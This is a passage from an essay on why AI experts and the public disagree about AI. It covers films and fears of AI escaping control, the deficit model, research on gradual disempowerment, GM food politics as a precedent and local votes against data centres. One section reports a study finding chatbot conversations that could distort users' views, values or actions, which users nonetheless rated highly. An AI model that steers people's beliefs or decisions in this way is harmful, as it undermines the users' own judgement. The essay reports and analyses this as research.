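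The inability to refuse AI explains the gap less well, because experts don't want AI to rule them either. They rated AI supervising private life at −67, lower than the public did. If the inability to refuse were the main cause of the gap, the groups should disagree most about systems that people can't escape. But some of the widest gaps in value are over promises such as AI acting according to moral concepts (60 points), raising the standard of living (45 points) or acting as a helper (42 points). It's hard to see why anyone would want to refuse these. More likely, the public doubts the promises or the people making them.

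Dread may well matter in an intermediate group of scenarios. The public rated the personal risk of AI flying aeroplanes 50 points higher than experts did, and the risk of AI driving cars 47 points higher. A passenger in either vehicle is trusting a machine with her physical safety. An engineer on board is too, but she may feel that she understands how the machine works, and that feeling can reduce dread whether or not it makes the journey safer.

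### What films can explain

Yam had noticed how often Pew's respondents brought up *The Terminator*. If films have taught people what to expect from AI, the public should be more likely than experts to expect what happens in films. The Aachen study fits this. Its public generally rated AI developments as less likely than the experts did, but rated it more likely that AI would have its own consciousness, regard humans as a threat or escape human control. The public rated the likelihood of AI escaping human control at +18 and the experts at −24, on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint.

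For some of these scenarios, though, careless answers could explain a large part of the difference. The experts rated the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at −76, near the bottom of the scale. Any group that answered partly at random would score closer to the middle, so the public's −20 may reflect careless answers as much as the influence of *The Terminator*.

Media coverage of AI has not been uniformly gloomy, either. Fast and Horvitz (2017), cited by Brauner and colleagues, analyzed three decades of AI coverage in The New York Times and found more positive articles than negative ones. Experts have presumably seen the same films as the public, and some went into the field because of science fiction.

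Films may influence which disasters people imagine more than how much they worry. Someone who has learned from films to expect hostile robots may give little thought to a software error in the electricity grid. That could be why the public thought a major AI accident less likely than experts did, even though it found a machine takeover more plausible.

### The case against blaming ignorance

Many scientists have assumed that people oppose a technology because they don't understand it, and that opposition will fade once it is explained. Sociologists call this the deficit model. Some of the AI researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed hold a version of it, since they named the public's misunderstanding of AI as their main worry.

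There is some evidence that knowing more about AI affects how people judge it. Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Crockett and colleagues (2020) in which computer science students trusted AI more, and saw less risk in it, than the general public did. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a companion analysis of the German public, found that age and gender made less difference to people's views when they had a high "readiness" for technology or AI. But the students had chosen their subject, so they may have trusted AI before they studied it. Readiness is also partly an attitude rather than a measure of knowledge.

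Other studies point the opposite way. Brauner and colleagues also report that Lee and colleagues (2024) found that people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT were more concerned about AI's risks. Siegrist and colleagues (2007) compared 375 laypeople with 46 experts on nanotechnology and concluded that differences in knowledge were not enough to explain why laypeople saw more risk.

Sociologists also argue that the deficit model misunderstands what the public is judging. The classic example comes from the British sociologist Brian Wynne, who studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto their hills. The government restricted sales of sheep, and its scientists expected the restrictions to last about three weeks. They lasted for years. The scientists had based their estimate on how caesium behaves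 in clay soil, but much of the land was peat. The farmers knew the land and how sheep graze on it, but found that officials took little interest in their knowledge.

Wynne argued that the farmers' distrust was a reasonable judgement about the institutions, based on experience with them. A leaflet about caesium would not have changed it. Someone who distrusts an AI company may similarly be asking who will be responsible when the system fails, whether the company would admit the failure, and who will make money in the meantime. Learning how a language model works would not answer any of these questions.

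This argument is persuasive about trust, but people who think AI will advance slowly can still be wrong about that, and evidence could correct them. The Aachen ratings suggest that better information would in some cases make people more negative about AI, because experts thought it much more likely than the public did that AI would favour certain groups of people. Someone who adopted all the experts' beliefs would expect both better health care and more discrimination.

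Education would not resolve some disagreements. A researcher's expertise can't settle how much security a bookkeeper should give up for cheaper goods. Brauner and colleagues accept part of this argument and recommend both educating the public and giving it a role in designing AI. Otherwise, they warn, we may get "Procrustean AI", named after the figure in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut off their limbs to make them fit his bed.

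### Insiders who study disempowerment

Some researchers who know AI well worry about disempowerment, so knowledge of AI does not by itself remove that worry. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control of its future without any sudden takeover by machines. They start from the fact that economies, governments and cultures have always needed people. A state needs workers to tax and soldiers to defend it, and a company needs employees and customers, so both have had to take some account of what those people want.

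As AI does more of the work, these institutions need people less. Each step can make sense to whoever takes it. A company lowers its costs by replacing staff with AI, and a competitor that refuses may go out of business. Eventually, people may still vote and shop but have little influence over what happens. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, current trends and incentives could lead to this even without a dramatic advance in AI, and preventing it would take international coordination and extensive regulation.

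The argument connects the everyday sense of disempowerment with the wider one, but it is about what could happen and provides no measurements. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The scenarios depend heavily on that assumption. People who see that they are losing influence may object while they still have enough to stop the process, and a political backlash could then help prevent gradual disempowerment.

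Anthropic has looked for disempowerment on a much smaller scale, in its customers' conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort someone's view of reality, lead them to value judgements that weren't really their own, or get them to act against their values. One example is a user who asks Claude for a message to his girlfriend and apparently sends it word for word.

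Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had the potential to badly distort the user's view of reality, about one in 2,100 to distort their value judgements, and about one in 6,000 to distort their actions. The rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships, and they rose over time. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment.

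That last finding fits the fear, common in Pew's open answers, that people will choose the easy option, since a chatbot that users rate highly may be worse for them. But the low rates don't show that the wider fear is exaggerated. Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm within single conversations, and someone who slowly stops thinking for themselves might never have a conversation that looks alarming. Claude is also meant only for adults, so the study doesn't show how chatbots affect school pupils.

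## Genetically modified food: an earlier gap between experts and the public

We know how the politics of genetically modified (GM) crops turned out, so they are a useful test case for whether the disagreement between experts and the public about AI will lead to political conflict. Scientists alter these plants' DNA in the laboratory, for example so that soya survives a weedkiller.

In 2014 Pew Research Center asked US adults and members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science whether GM food was generally safe to eat. Its 2015 report, *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society*, found that 88% of the scientists and 37% of the public said it was. The 51-point gap was the widest on any of the 13 issues Pew compared, and about as wide as the gap ten years later over whether AI would benefit people personally. The scientists came from every discipline, so most were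 probably not specialists in crops or food safety.

Later surveys covered only the public and asked a slightly different question. Pew Research Center (2018) found that the share of Americans who thought GM food was worse for health than other food rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018. Funk (2020), in *About half of U.S. adults are wary of health effects*, reported that it was 51% in October 2019. But some of these opinions were weakly held. Conrow, a journalist who covers biotechnology, reported that when Pew let people say they didn't know enough to judge, 33% of Americans did, while 38% called GM food unsafe and 27% called it safe.

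### Two outcomes

In Europe the disagreement became a long political fight. The first GM soya arrived from the United States in November 1996, and the environmental group Greenpeace began a Europe-wide campaign against it. A month later the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved a GM maize that only one member state, France, had been willing to vote for. Austria, Luxembourg and Italy banned it within months, though Italy soon reversed its ban. The EU approved no new GM crops between April 1998 and 2004, when it resumed approvals only under strict rules. In 2018 its highest court applied those rules to gene-edited crops too, while the US Department of Agriculture exempted some gene-edited crops from regulation, as Pacific Standard's *The Less People Understand Science, the More Afraid of GMOs They Are* noted.

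American farmers adopted GM seeds faster than almost any earlier farming technology. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* (Lynch and Vogel, 2001) reported that the area planted with them grew fifteenfold between 1996 and 1998. By late 1999, about 60% of the food in American grocery shops came from GM seeds, but only a third of Americans knew that supermarkets sold GM food.

In a January 1999 poll for Time magazine, 81% of Americans supported compulsory labels on GM food, and members of Congress introduced a labelling bill that November. President Obama signed a labelling law in 2016, according to Scientific American's *How well do Americans understand the science of GMOs and organic foods*. The law was fairly modest and came 17 years after the poll.

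The gap may have been much narrower in the United States than in Europe when GM food was new, so we can't assume that the same gap led to different politics in the two places. In a 1995 survey that Lynch and Vogel cite, only 21% of Americans considered genetic engineering a serious health hazard, compared with 57% of Germans, 39% of Britons and 38% of the French. By the time Pew measured the 51-point gap, Americans had been eating GM food for nearly two decades. The American case therefore shows that a wide gap can exist without much conflict once a technology is established, but it is weaker evidence of what a wide gap would have done at the start.

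Comparing European countries gives a better test of whether the number of worried people determined how much conflict there was. Germans were more worried than the British or the French in 1995, yet between 1997 and 2000 the conflict was fiercest in Britain and France and relatively mild in Germany.

Some company leaders failed to see the conflict over GM food coming, and so did Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001), who studied it in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*. When they planned their study in 1996 and early 1997, they chose France as a country with plenty of GM research and no public controversy, and Germany as the country with the most heated debate. By the time they did the research, they had to explain why controversy had erupted in France.

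### Why Europe fought and America mostly didn't

Marris and colleagues argue that the intensity of a controversy depends mainly on mobilisation, meaning how many people are willing and able to act, whether they have somewhere to take their objections, and whether organised groups support them. Campaigners can't create a lasting controversy unless people already have concerns it can build on, but those concerns can exist for years without producing one.

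BSE, or mad cow disease, had recently given many Europeans a reason to distrust food regulators. For years the British government had insisted that beef was safe to eat despite an epidemic of the disease in cattle. In March 1996, eight months before GM soya arrived, it announced that ten people had a fatal brain disease, probably caught from infected cattle. Lynch and Vogel consider it "impossible to exaggerate" how much this failure affected European attitudes to GM food. In Britain, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight*, people came to trust Greenpeace more than their own government.

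The people Marris and colleagues interviewed also brought up BSE constantly, but they cited it alongside many other affairs as an example of how regulators normally behave. If they described themselves accurately, they had little trust in regulators to begin with, so the scandal did not destroy it. BSE may have mattered more because it gave campaigners and journalists a story that everybody already knew.

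European objectors also had more governments to lobby, and if one turned them down they could try another. A company that wanted to sell a GM crop across the EU had to apply to every member state, and any of them could object. A government could temporarily ban even an approved crop if it had reason to think it was dangerous. In June 1999, five of the 15 governments declared that they would suspend new approvals.

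In the United States, by contrast, a White House working group had decided privately in the 1980s that existing laws were enough. The Food and Drug Administration ruled in 1994 that a food did not need a full scientific review merely because it was genetically engineered. Bernauer and Meins conclude in *Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (2003) that this centralised system largely kept campaigners out of policy-making.

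Americans' greater acceptance of GM food doesn't seem to come from a more relaxed attitude to risks in food generally. Lynch and Vogel point out that until the mid-1980s the United States usually regulated such risks more strictly than Europe did. In 1989, after an American environmental group campaigned against Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, the government banned it on weak evidence, which no other country did. The British ate plenty of processed food but still objected fiercely to GM ingredients.

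European campaigners made faster progress through shops than through governments. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, removed GM soya from a range of its products, and Sainsbury's and other supermarkets later removed GM ingredients from their own brands. Unilever's German division cancelled an order for 650,000 tonnes of American soya unless the supplier could guarantee that none of it was GM. Dropping GM soya is the safe choice for a supermarket even if only a tenth of its customers object, provided hardly anyone insists on it.

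*Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) compares the British campaign with a similar one in the United States. The British campaigners effectively closed their country's market to GM food, while the Americans achieved almost nothing. Schurman and Munro attribute much of the difference to how the food industry was organised. Some American companies, including McDonald's and the baby-food maker Gerber, said they would avoid GM crops, but few others followed.

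The benefits of the first GM crops went mostly to farmers and seed companies. Shoppers saw no obvious improvement in price or quality, so few had a reason to defend the crops. This helps explain who did defend them, but not why Europe and the United States differed, because American shoppers gained no more than European ones. Bernauer and Meins found that farmers, seed companies and food producers formed a strong alliance in favour of GM crops in the United States, while campaigners helped to split the equivalent alliance in Europe. Europe's biotechnology industry was also smaller, with about 39,000 employees against 153,000 in the United States, according to figures from Lynch and Vogel that Just Food reported.

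Protest could also divide a company internally. Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009), in *From Streets to Suites*, studied German pharmaceutical firms and found that protest weakened the executives who championed biotechnology and made investment look less certain. Some firms then moved money away from biotechnology projects in Germany.

Frey's view that people judge a technology by its effect on their incomes doesn't fit this case well. Most of the Europeans who objected to GM food were shoppers with no job or business at stake. Lynch and Vogel found little sign that the restrictions were meant to protect European farmers from American competition. Europe grew hardly any soya, and the restrictions probably made animal feed more expensive.

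### What officials thought the public meant

The study by Marris and colleagues is the best evidence on whether insiders misjudged the public, because it examined both groups. Between September 1998 and October 1999, they ran 55 discussion groups with 432 people in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They chose people who seemed likely to disagree, such as churchgoers, the unemployed, parents of young children and people with a scientific education. They also interviewed officials, company staff and campaigners, read their documents and sat in on their meetings.

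The researchers were surprised that the groups made much the same arguments in every country, even though the level of political conflict over GM crops varied greatly. Most participants were neither for nor against GM crops as such. They asked why anyone needed the crops, who would benefit, who had decided to develop them, and who would be responsible if something went wrong. They also wanted to know why nobody had told them about GM ingredients before the food went on sale.

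Officials and companies tended to attribute these questions to ignorance of science. They often cited a European survey that asked whether it was true that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while GM tomatoes do, and told one another that 70% of the public believed this. In fact, 35% said it was true, 35% gave the right answer, and 30% said they didn't know. In any case, learning that all tomatoes have genes would not have answered the question of who would bear the consequences of a mistake.

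Officials also wrongly thought that the public demanded zero risk. Participants assumed that nobody could foresee every effect of a new technology, and they distrusted claims that there was no uncertainty. Companies gained little by promising that GM crops would feed the world. Participants thought this was a good aim but saw no sign that the companies were seriously pursuing it, and many thought the promise was a marketing ploy. At meetings run by scientists, officials or companies, the organisers regularly cut off people who raised wider political questions and told them that this was not the right place.

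In 1998 Monsanto, the American company that sold most of the GM seed, spent $1.6 million on advertisements in Britain and France to improve its image. The share of British consumers with a negative opinion of GM food rose from 44% before the campaign to 51% after it. The advertisements failed to prevent this rise, but they may not have caused it, because the press was attacking GM food at the same time.

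In the terms used for AI, officials mistook a gap in priorities for a gap in knowledge. Wiblin expects the leaders of AI companies to be surprised in much the same way. Campaigners misjudged the public too. Greenpeace concentrated on the health risks to shoppers, partly because it, like the officials, assumed that people cared mainly about themselves.

Marris and colleagues go further and call these misunderstandings a key cause of the deadlock in Europe, but their evidence for this is weaker. Discussion groups show how people reason but not how many hold each view, and the account of what officials believed is a composite drawn mostly from interviews. American officials dismissed objections in much the same way. The US agriculture secretary, Dan Glickman, said that "sound science must trump passion", yet the crops kept spreading there. Evidently, misreading the public doesn't start a conflict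 by itself, though it can make one worse.

### When a gap becomes a conflict

The history of GM food suggests that a wide gap is more likely to turn into political conflict under these conditions:

- People notice the technology before it is established.
- Earlier failures have given them reason to distrust regulators.
- Organised groups are ready to campaign.
- Objectors can appeal to several authorities, any of which can delay or refuse approval.
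- Businesses can drop the product at little cost to themselves.
- The benefits go mainly to producers, and the producers are divided.

Europe met nearly all of these conditions in the late 1990s and the United States met few, so comparing them can't show which conditions are essential. A country that met only three might turn out like either one.

Several of the conditions apply differently to AI. European shoppers did not ask for GM soya and could not tell when they were eating it, whereas about half of American adults have chosen to use a chatbot and would notice if it disappeared. But people don't choose the AI that an employer uses to sort their job applications, which makes it closer to an unlabelled ingredient. Americans' wish to know when AI has made a picture or a text also resembles the demand for labels on GM food. Some participants in the European groups wanted labels not only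 for their own safety but also so that they could boycott a product and send its maker a message.

A business that gives up AI may also lose more than a supermarket that changes its soya supplier. A bank that has replaced half its call centre with AI would have to hire people again, which would be worthwhile only if the customers who objected were numerous or very angry. Workers have a stronger reason to object to AI than shoppers had to object to GM food, because most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, while few people feared losing their job to GM food.

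The largest difference between the two cases is that experts are more divided over AI than they were over GM food. Collins's *Do Scientists Understand Genetically Modified Foods?* reported that the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine had found no persuasive evidence that GM crops had harmed health or the environment. Yet two thirds of Americans told Pew in 2014 that scientists did not clearly understand the health effects. AI experts disagree even about whether AI could kill everyone, so the public would be right to think them divided. Campaigners against AI can quote some of these experts, whereas campaigners against GM food had to argue with most scientists. Conflict over AI could therefore grow even if the gap between experts and the public narrowed.

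American politicians also have more encouragement to act on AI than they had on GM food. According to WILL's *Americans Don't Trust Scientists' Take On Food Issues*, only 24% of Americans in 2016 wanted elected officials to have a major role in GM food policy, and Republicans and Democrats were almost equally wary of the food. On AI, most Americans worry more about too little regulation than too much.

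## Local opposition to data centres

Americans who worry about AI can oppose the construction of data centres, the buildings full of computers where AI models run. They have no similar way to block a chatbot, which can be released without planning permission, whereas European campaigners could keep genetically modified soya off supermarket shelves. To build a large data centre, a company needs suitably zoned land, environmental permits, a connection to the electricity grid and often a lot of water for cooling. A town council, a county board or a state can refuse or delay these, and many of the officials involved have to face local voters.

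The benefits and burdens of a data centre also fall on different people. Somebody in Boston can use a chatbot that runs in Ohio, while the data centre's neighbours hear the cooling fans and may help pay for new power lines. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident, said in remarks reported by Fortune (2026) that when a utility improves its infrastructure, the cost "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility". She could believe this without having any opinion about AI, so the fights over data centres may have little to do with the gap between insiders and the public.

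### Counting the stopped projects

Most widely quoted figures on local opposition to data centres come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs. According to Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026), Data Center Watch has tracked these disputes since 2023. It adds up the value of projects that opponents have blocked or delayed, and counts the groups organising against them.

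| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to early 2025 | $64 billion | 142 |
| 2025 | $156 billion | 396 |
| January to March 2026 | $130 billion | 833 |

The first row comes from Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* and probably overlaps slightly with the second. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) gives the total for 2025. The latest figure covers at least 75 projects, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). By then, opposition groups were active in 49 states, up from 24 in the first report.

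These totals combine blocked projects with delayed ones, which may still go ahead. In the first report, opponents had blocked only $18 billion of the $64 billion in projects and delayed the rest. Headlines tend to omit this distinction. Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion*, for example, described all of them as "successfully blocked".

The totals can also rise simply because companies are proposing more and larger data centres. Showing that opponents are winning more often would require knowing the total value of all proposed projects. A few giant projects can dominate the totals. The 75 projects averaged about $1.7 billion, but one campus under construction in Wisconsin is worth $15 billion.

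Data Center Watch calls the jump a "structural shift" rather than a "cyclical spike", but three months of data is limited support for that conclusion. It also sells a detailed version of its report, so it has some financial interest in the trend looking dramatic. However, there is separate evidence from state legislatures that opposition was spreading. Legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026. As of June, 14 states had considered a data-centre moratorium (a temporary legal halt to approving or building data centres), according to the Rockefeller Institute. Maine's legislature was the first to pass one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April.

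### Would you want one nearby?

In March 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. More than 60% of Republicans were opposed. Gallup recruits its respondents at random.

Opposition seems to have been lower in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported a September poll in which 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby, and an Ipsos survey late that year found that nearly half did not want one. But the pollsters asked different questions, and Gallup's mention of AI may have put some people off. Annenberg interviewed the same people in the spring and summer of 2026, so its results are better evidence of a rise.

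Living in a state with many data centres doesn't seem to reassure people. Ohio has more than 200 in operation, and 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new ones in an October poll by Bowling Green State University (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Most Ohioans presumably don't live next to one, though, so the poll is weak evidence of how people who do feel.

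### New York's pause

On 4 June 2026 New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would bar the state for one year from issuing permits to new data centres that draw 20 megawatts or more. It would also create separate electricity and water rates for large data centres. Its Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, said in the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* that it would add protections for workers.

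Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat up for re-election, had said that municipalities should decide. WIRED reported that environmental, faith and labour groups pressed her for weeks to sign the bill. On 14 July she signed a narrower executive order instead, and her office said she was still reviewing the bill. Her staff told Axios that an order was the fastest route (*New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*, 2026). No state had previously imposed a statewide pause.

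The order applies to data centres that can draw at least 50 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 40,000 American homes. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains that the state's environmental department must stop processing applications for permits it has discretion to refuse, unless it had already judged the application complete. Towns can still issue permits, and the department can still give routine approvals that it has no discretion to refuse. The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

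Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) warns against calling New York's order a blanket ban. Davis Polk suggests that developers consider whether they can shrink a project to below 50 megawatts. The length of the pause is also less certain than the "one year" in most descriptions. Hochul said it would last up to a year, but Davis Polk told clients that it runs until the state's Department of Public Service finishes a study of data centres' environmental effects, and called this period "indefinite".

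How much the pause hurts the industry depends on what developers would otherwise have built. New York had four hyperscale (very large) data centres in operation and applications for 39 more, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. Developers had asked the state's grid operator for connections totalling nearly 12,000 megawatts, about 18 times the 657 megawatts operating in the whole New York–New Jersey market at the end of 2025. They may not have intended to build all of it, since a developer can ask for connections in several places and then choose one. The New York–New Jersey market is still small compared with Virginia's 11,275 megawatts, so a pause in Virginia would have hurt the industry much more.

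Business groups said Hochul's order could damage the state's economy (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). Some labour groups had lobbied for the legislature's bill, but Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, said a moratorium "kills good-paying union jobs". Some environmental campaigners thought the order was too weak. Eric Wood of the New York Public Interest Research Group described it as halfway between the technology industry and Hochul's constituents, and Food & Water Watch wanted a pause of about three years.

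Hochul still faced pressure after the order. *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026), a local news report, said that about 200 people gathered in Lansing, in the Finger Lakes region, to demand that she sign the legislature's version. *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026) reported on 21 September that Hochul had announced further rules on transparency, safety and incident reporting.

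The state's economic development agency has also outlined what developers should offer host communities, according to Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline*. Hochul's order required the agency to cover local hiring, wages and a developer-financed fund for needs such as energy bills and childcare. Officials must hold a technical conference on grid connections by the end of December 2026 and publish proposals by 12 February 2027. Hochul plans to seek legislation in 2027 on tax incentives and on who pays for infrastructure.

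### Forty votes out of 41

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres, and the side that favoured restricting or opposing development won 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026) sorts the results in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for Ballotpedia, a non-profit that tracks American elections.

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
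| Approved a full or partial ban | 17 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved other limits, such as zoning or a public vote | 5 |
| Approved an advisory statement against data centres | 2 |
| Rejected rezoning or another step towards building | 6 |
| Rejected an advisory statement in favour | 7 |

Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres. Voters had also favoured limits in all six local votes held earlier in the year. Three more votes were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

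The 40-to-1 tally overstates how strongly the country as a whole opposes data centres. Data centres usually reach the ballot where a developer has proposed one or residents have organised against them, and most towns have seen neither. Nine of the 40 votes were advisory. Four of the others were rezoning questions in Wilmington, Ohio, so the same electorate is counted four times.

Voters said yes to restricting data centres and no to helping them, so the wording of the questions can't explain the results. It's also hard to attribute the results to one party, because the Gallup poll had found that most Republicans, and most Americans overall, opposed a local data centre.

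### The ban in Monterey Park

One of the earlier votes took place in Monterey Park, a city in Los Angeles County. DigiCo, an Australian developer, had proposed a data centre of 247,000 square feet at 1977 Saturn Avenue. The nearest home was less than 500 feet away. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, forecasts put the building's electricity use at triple that of everyone else in the city combined. (Leodex's *Monterey Park becomes first US city to ban data centers* reports the opponents' claim as a tripling of the city's consumption. Three times as much as everyone else would mean quadrupling it.)

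In January 2026 the city council imposed a temporary moratorium. In March it voted unanimously to let residents decide on a permanent ban, and in April it made the moratorium indefinite. Residents then approved the ban by 10,321 votes to 1,362, or 88%, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Only another public vote can reverse the ban.

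Supporters said the measure would protect air quality, drinking water and public health, and prevent higher electricity and water rates. Residents also complained about how close the site was to homes. These objections don't depend on what the computers would be used for, since a data centre that stored photographs would also need power and cooling. But demand for AI is a large part of why developers now want such big data centres.

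The connection with AI was more obvious in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where the developer Vantage planned the $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle. The 670-acre site had an estimated power demand of 3.5 gigawatts, according to Ballotpedia, or 70 times New York's threshold. But the measure that residents approved by about two to one in April applied to future projects (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). It requires the city to get voters' approval before offering large tax breaks to developers.

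### Neighbours' complaints and fear of AI

Opponents elsewhere give similar reasons. Data Center Watch lists higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space as common concerns, and describes opponents' motives as largely local. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) attributes the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and connects them with years of work by Black environmental organisers. In *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, King (2026) quotes Hochul as saying that progress "shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" and reports that she also named water and noise.

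The rules mostly aren't specific to AI. New York's order also applies to ordinary cloud storage, yet it exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power for AI research in the state. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, approved a measure that requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, which could include a factory.

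National polls also suggest that many opponents of data centres have no particular fear of AI. Gallup found that seven in ten adults opposed a local data centre, while in Pew's June 2026 survey 52% were more concerned than excited about AI. Even if all of that 52% opposed a local data centre, at least a quarter of opponents would be excited about AI, have mixed feelings or not know. This estimate is rough because it combines two surveys taken three months apart. Annenberg's interviews support it, since opposition to data centres rose without a matching change in people's expectations of AI.

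Still, the reasons people give in public may understate how much AI matters to them. A planning board can refuse a building because of its noise or water use, but it would struggle to justify refusing one because AI might take jobs or make children lazy. A resident who fears for her job therefore has good reason to talk about the water supply instead. She may also sincerely object to the water use, and may not know which worry brought her to the meeting.

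Opinions about AI could also affect how much nuisance people will accept from a data centre. People tolerate a noisy hospital because they want one nearby. Much of the public expects little good from AI, and so has less reason to tolerate a noisy data centre. New York's exemptions for medicine, education and research fit this explanation, though officials may have had other motives. If the explanation is right, the gap in optimism contributes to the conflict more through low expectations of benefit than through fear.

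A pollster could test this fairly cheaply by dividing a random sample into four groups and asking each about a different proposal: a data centre for AI, a data centre for hospital records, a data centre for unspecified uses, and a warehouse with the same noise and demand for power. If opposition were equally high in all four groups, it would have little to do with AI.

### Who pays for the power

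Data centres can push other people's electricity bills up or down. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on power stations and wires and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so it charges everyone 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 500 million. If supplying it adds $20 million a year to the utility's costs, the utility can spread $120 million over 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours and charge 8 cents. If supplying it adds $80 million instead, perhaps because the utility has to build a power station, the price rises to 12 cents.

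Households fare worst if a data centre never opens after the utility has committed to spending the extra $80 million a year. The original customers then have to cover the full $180 million, at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. To address this risk, New York's order directs regulators to consider an insurance pool for equipment that ends up unused. It also directs them to consider making data centres pay in advance for grid improvements.

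Whether a data centre raises other customers' bills depends on what it costs to supply and how the state divides that cost. In the example, a regulator could put the data centre in a separate rate class and charge it the whole $80 million, or 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, leaving everyone else's rate at 10 cents. New Jersey moved in this direction in July 2026, when Governor Mikie Sherrill signed a law creating a separate process for setting data centres' rates. readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a press release urging New York to follow, cites work from Harvard Law School to argue that new fossil-fuel plants for data centres can drive up rates where protections are inadequate. That supports the residents' worry that their bills could rise, but doesn't show that data centres caused any particular increase.

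Residents can't easily tell how much of a rise in their electricity bills comes from a data centre and how much from gas prices or repairs to old wires, so they may blame a data centre for an increase it did not cause. But they are right to ask who will pay for the next data centre, and a town vote may be their only chance to influence the answer.

### What developers offer

Supporters of data centres say the centres bring growth and tax revenue to places that have long needed both (Fortune, 2025). The sums can be very large for a small town. If a town taxed property at 1% of its value, a $15 billion campus would owe $150 million a year. But towns often compete for such projects by offering tax breaks, and larger breaks weaken this argument more. Voters in Perry, Ohio, decided in November that developers of very large data centres must give the community financial guarantees to receive certain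 tax incentives.

The promise of jobs has mostly persuaded the people who would get them to support data centres. Building a data centre employs many electricians and pipefitters, which explains McManus's objection to New York's pause. A finished data centre needs few staff for its size, so neighbours who work in shops or offices have little reason to expect jobs there.

Companies have also promised to pay for their own power. In January 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of supplying its data centres, and would not ask local governments to reduce its property taxes. If Microsoft keeps this promise, it would address two of the most common complaints. The votes in Port Washington, Monterey Park and elsewhere came later, but they are weak evidence of whether the promise reduces opposition, because other developers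 were behind many of the projects.

Officials have tended to want such offers written into law. Before her order, Hochul had moved to make data centres supply their own power or pay a premium, according to The New York Times' *New York Enacts Nation’s First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). This makes sense because a town that relies on a voluntary promise has little recourse if the company changes its plans or sells the site.

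Paying for power would not have satisfied everyone in Monterey Park, because the data centre would still have stood less than 500 feet from a home. A developer could have addressed that complaint by choosing another site or building something smaller, but neither change would have satisfied a resident who mainly objected to AI itself.

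## AI money and AI voters in the 2026 US midterm elections

Americans elected a new Congress on the same day that towns in ten states voted on data centres. AI executives and investors had spent more than a year trying to influence who won seats, largely because Congress can decide whether states may keep making their own AI laws.

### What the money was for

Federal pre-emption means a national law or rule stops US states from making or enforcing their own. Suppose New York requires AI companies to report serious accidents and Texas doesn't. If Congress overrides state AI laws without requiring reports itself, New York's rule no longer applies. If Congress does require them, companies in Texas have to report accidents too. So pre-emption can weaken or strengthen regulation, depending on what replaces the state laws. Any company would find one set of rules easier to follow than fifty, but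 a company that dislikes regulation will also want those rules to be weak.

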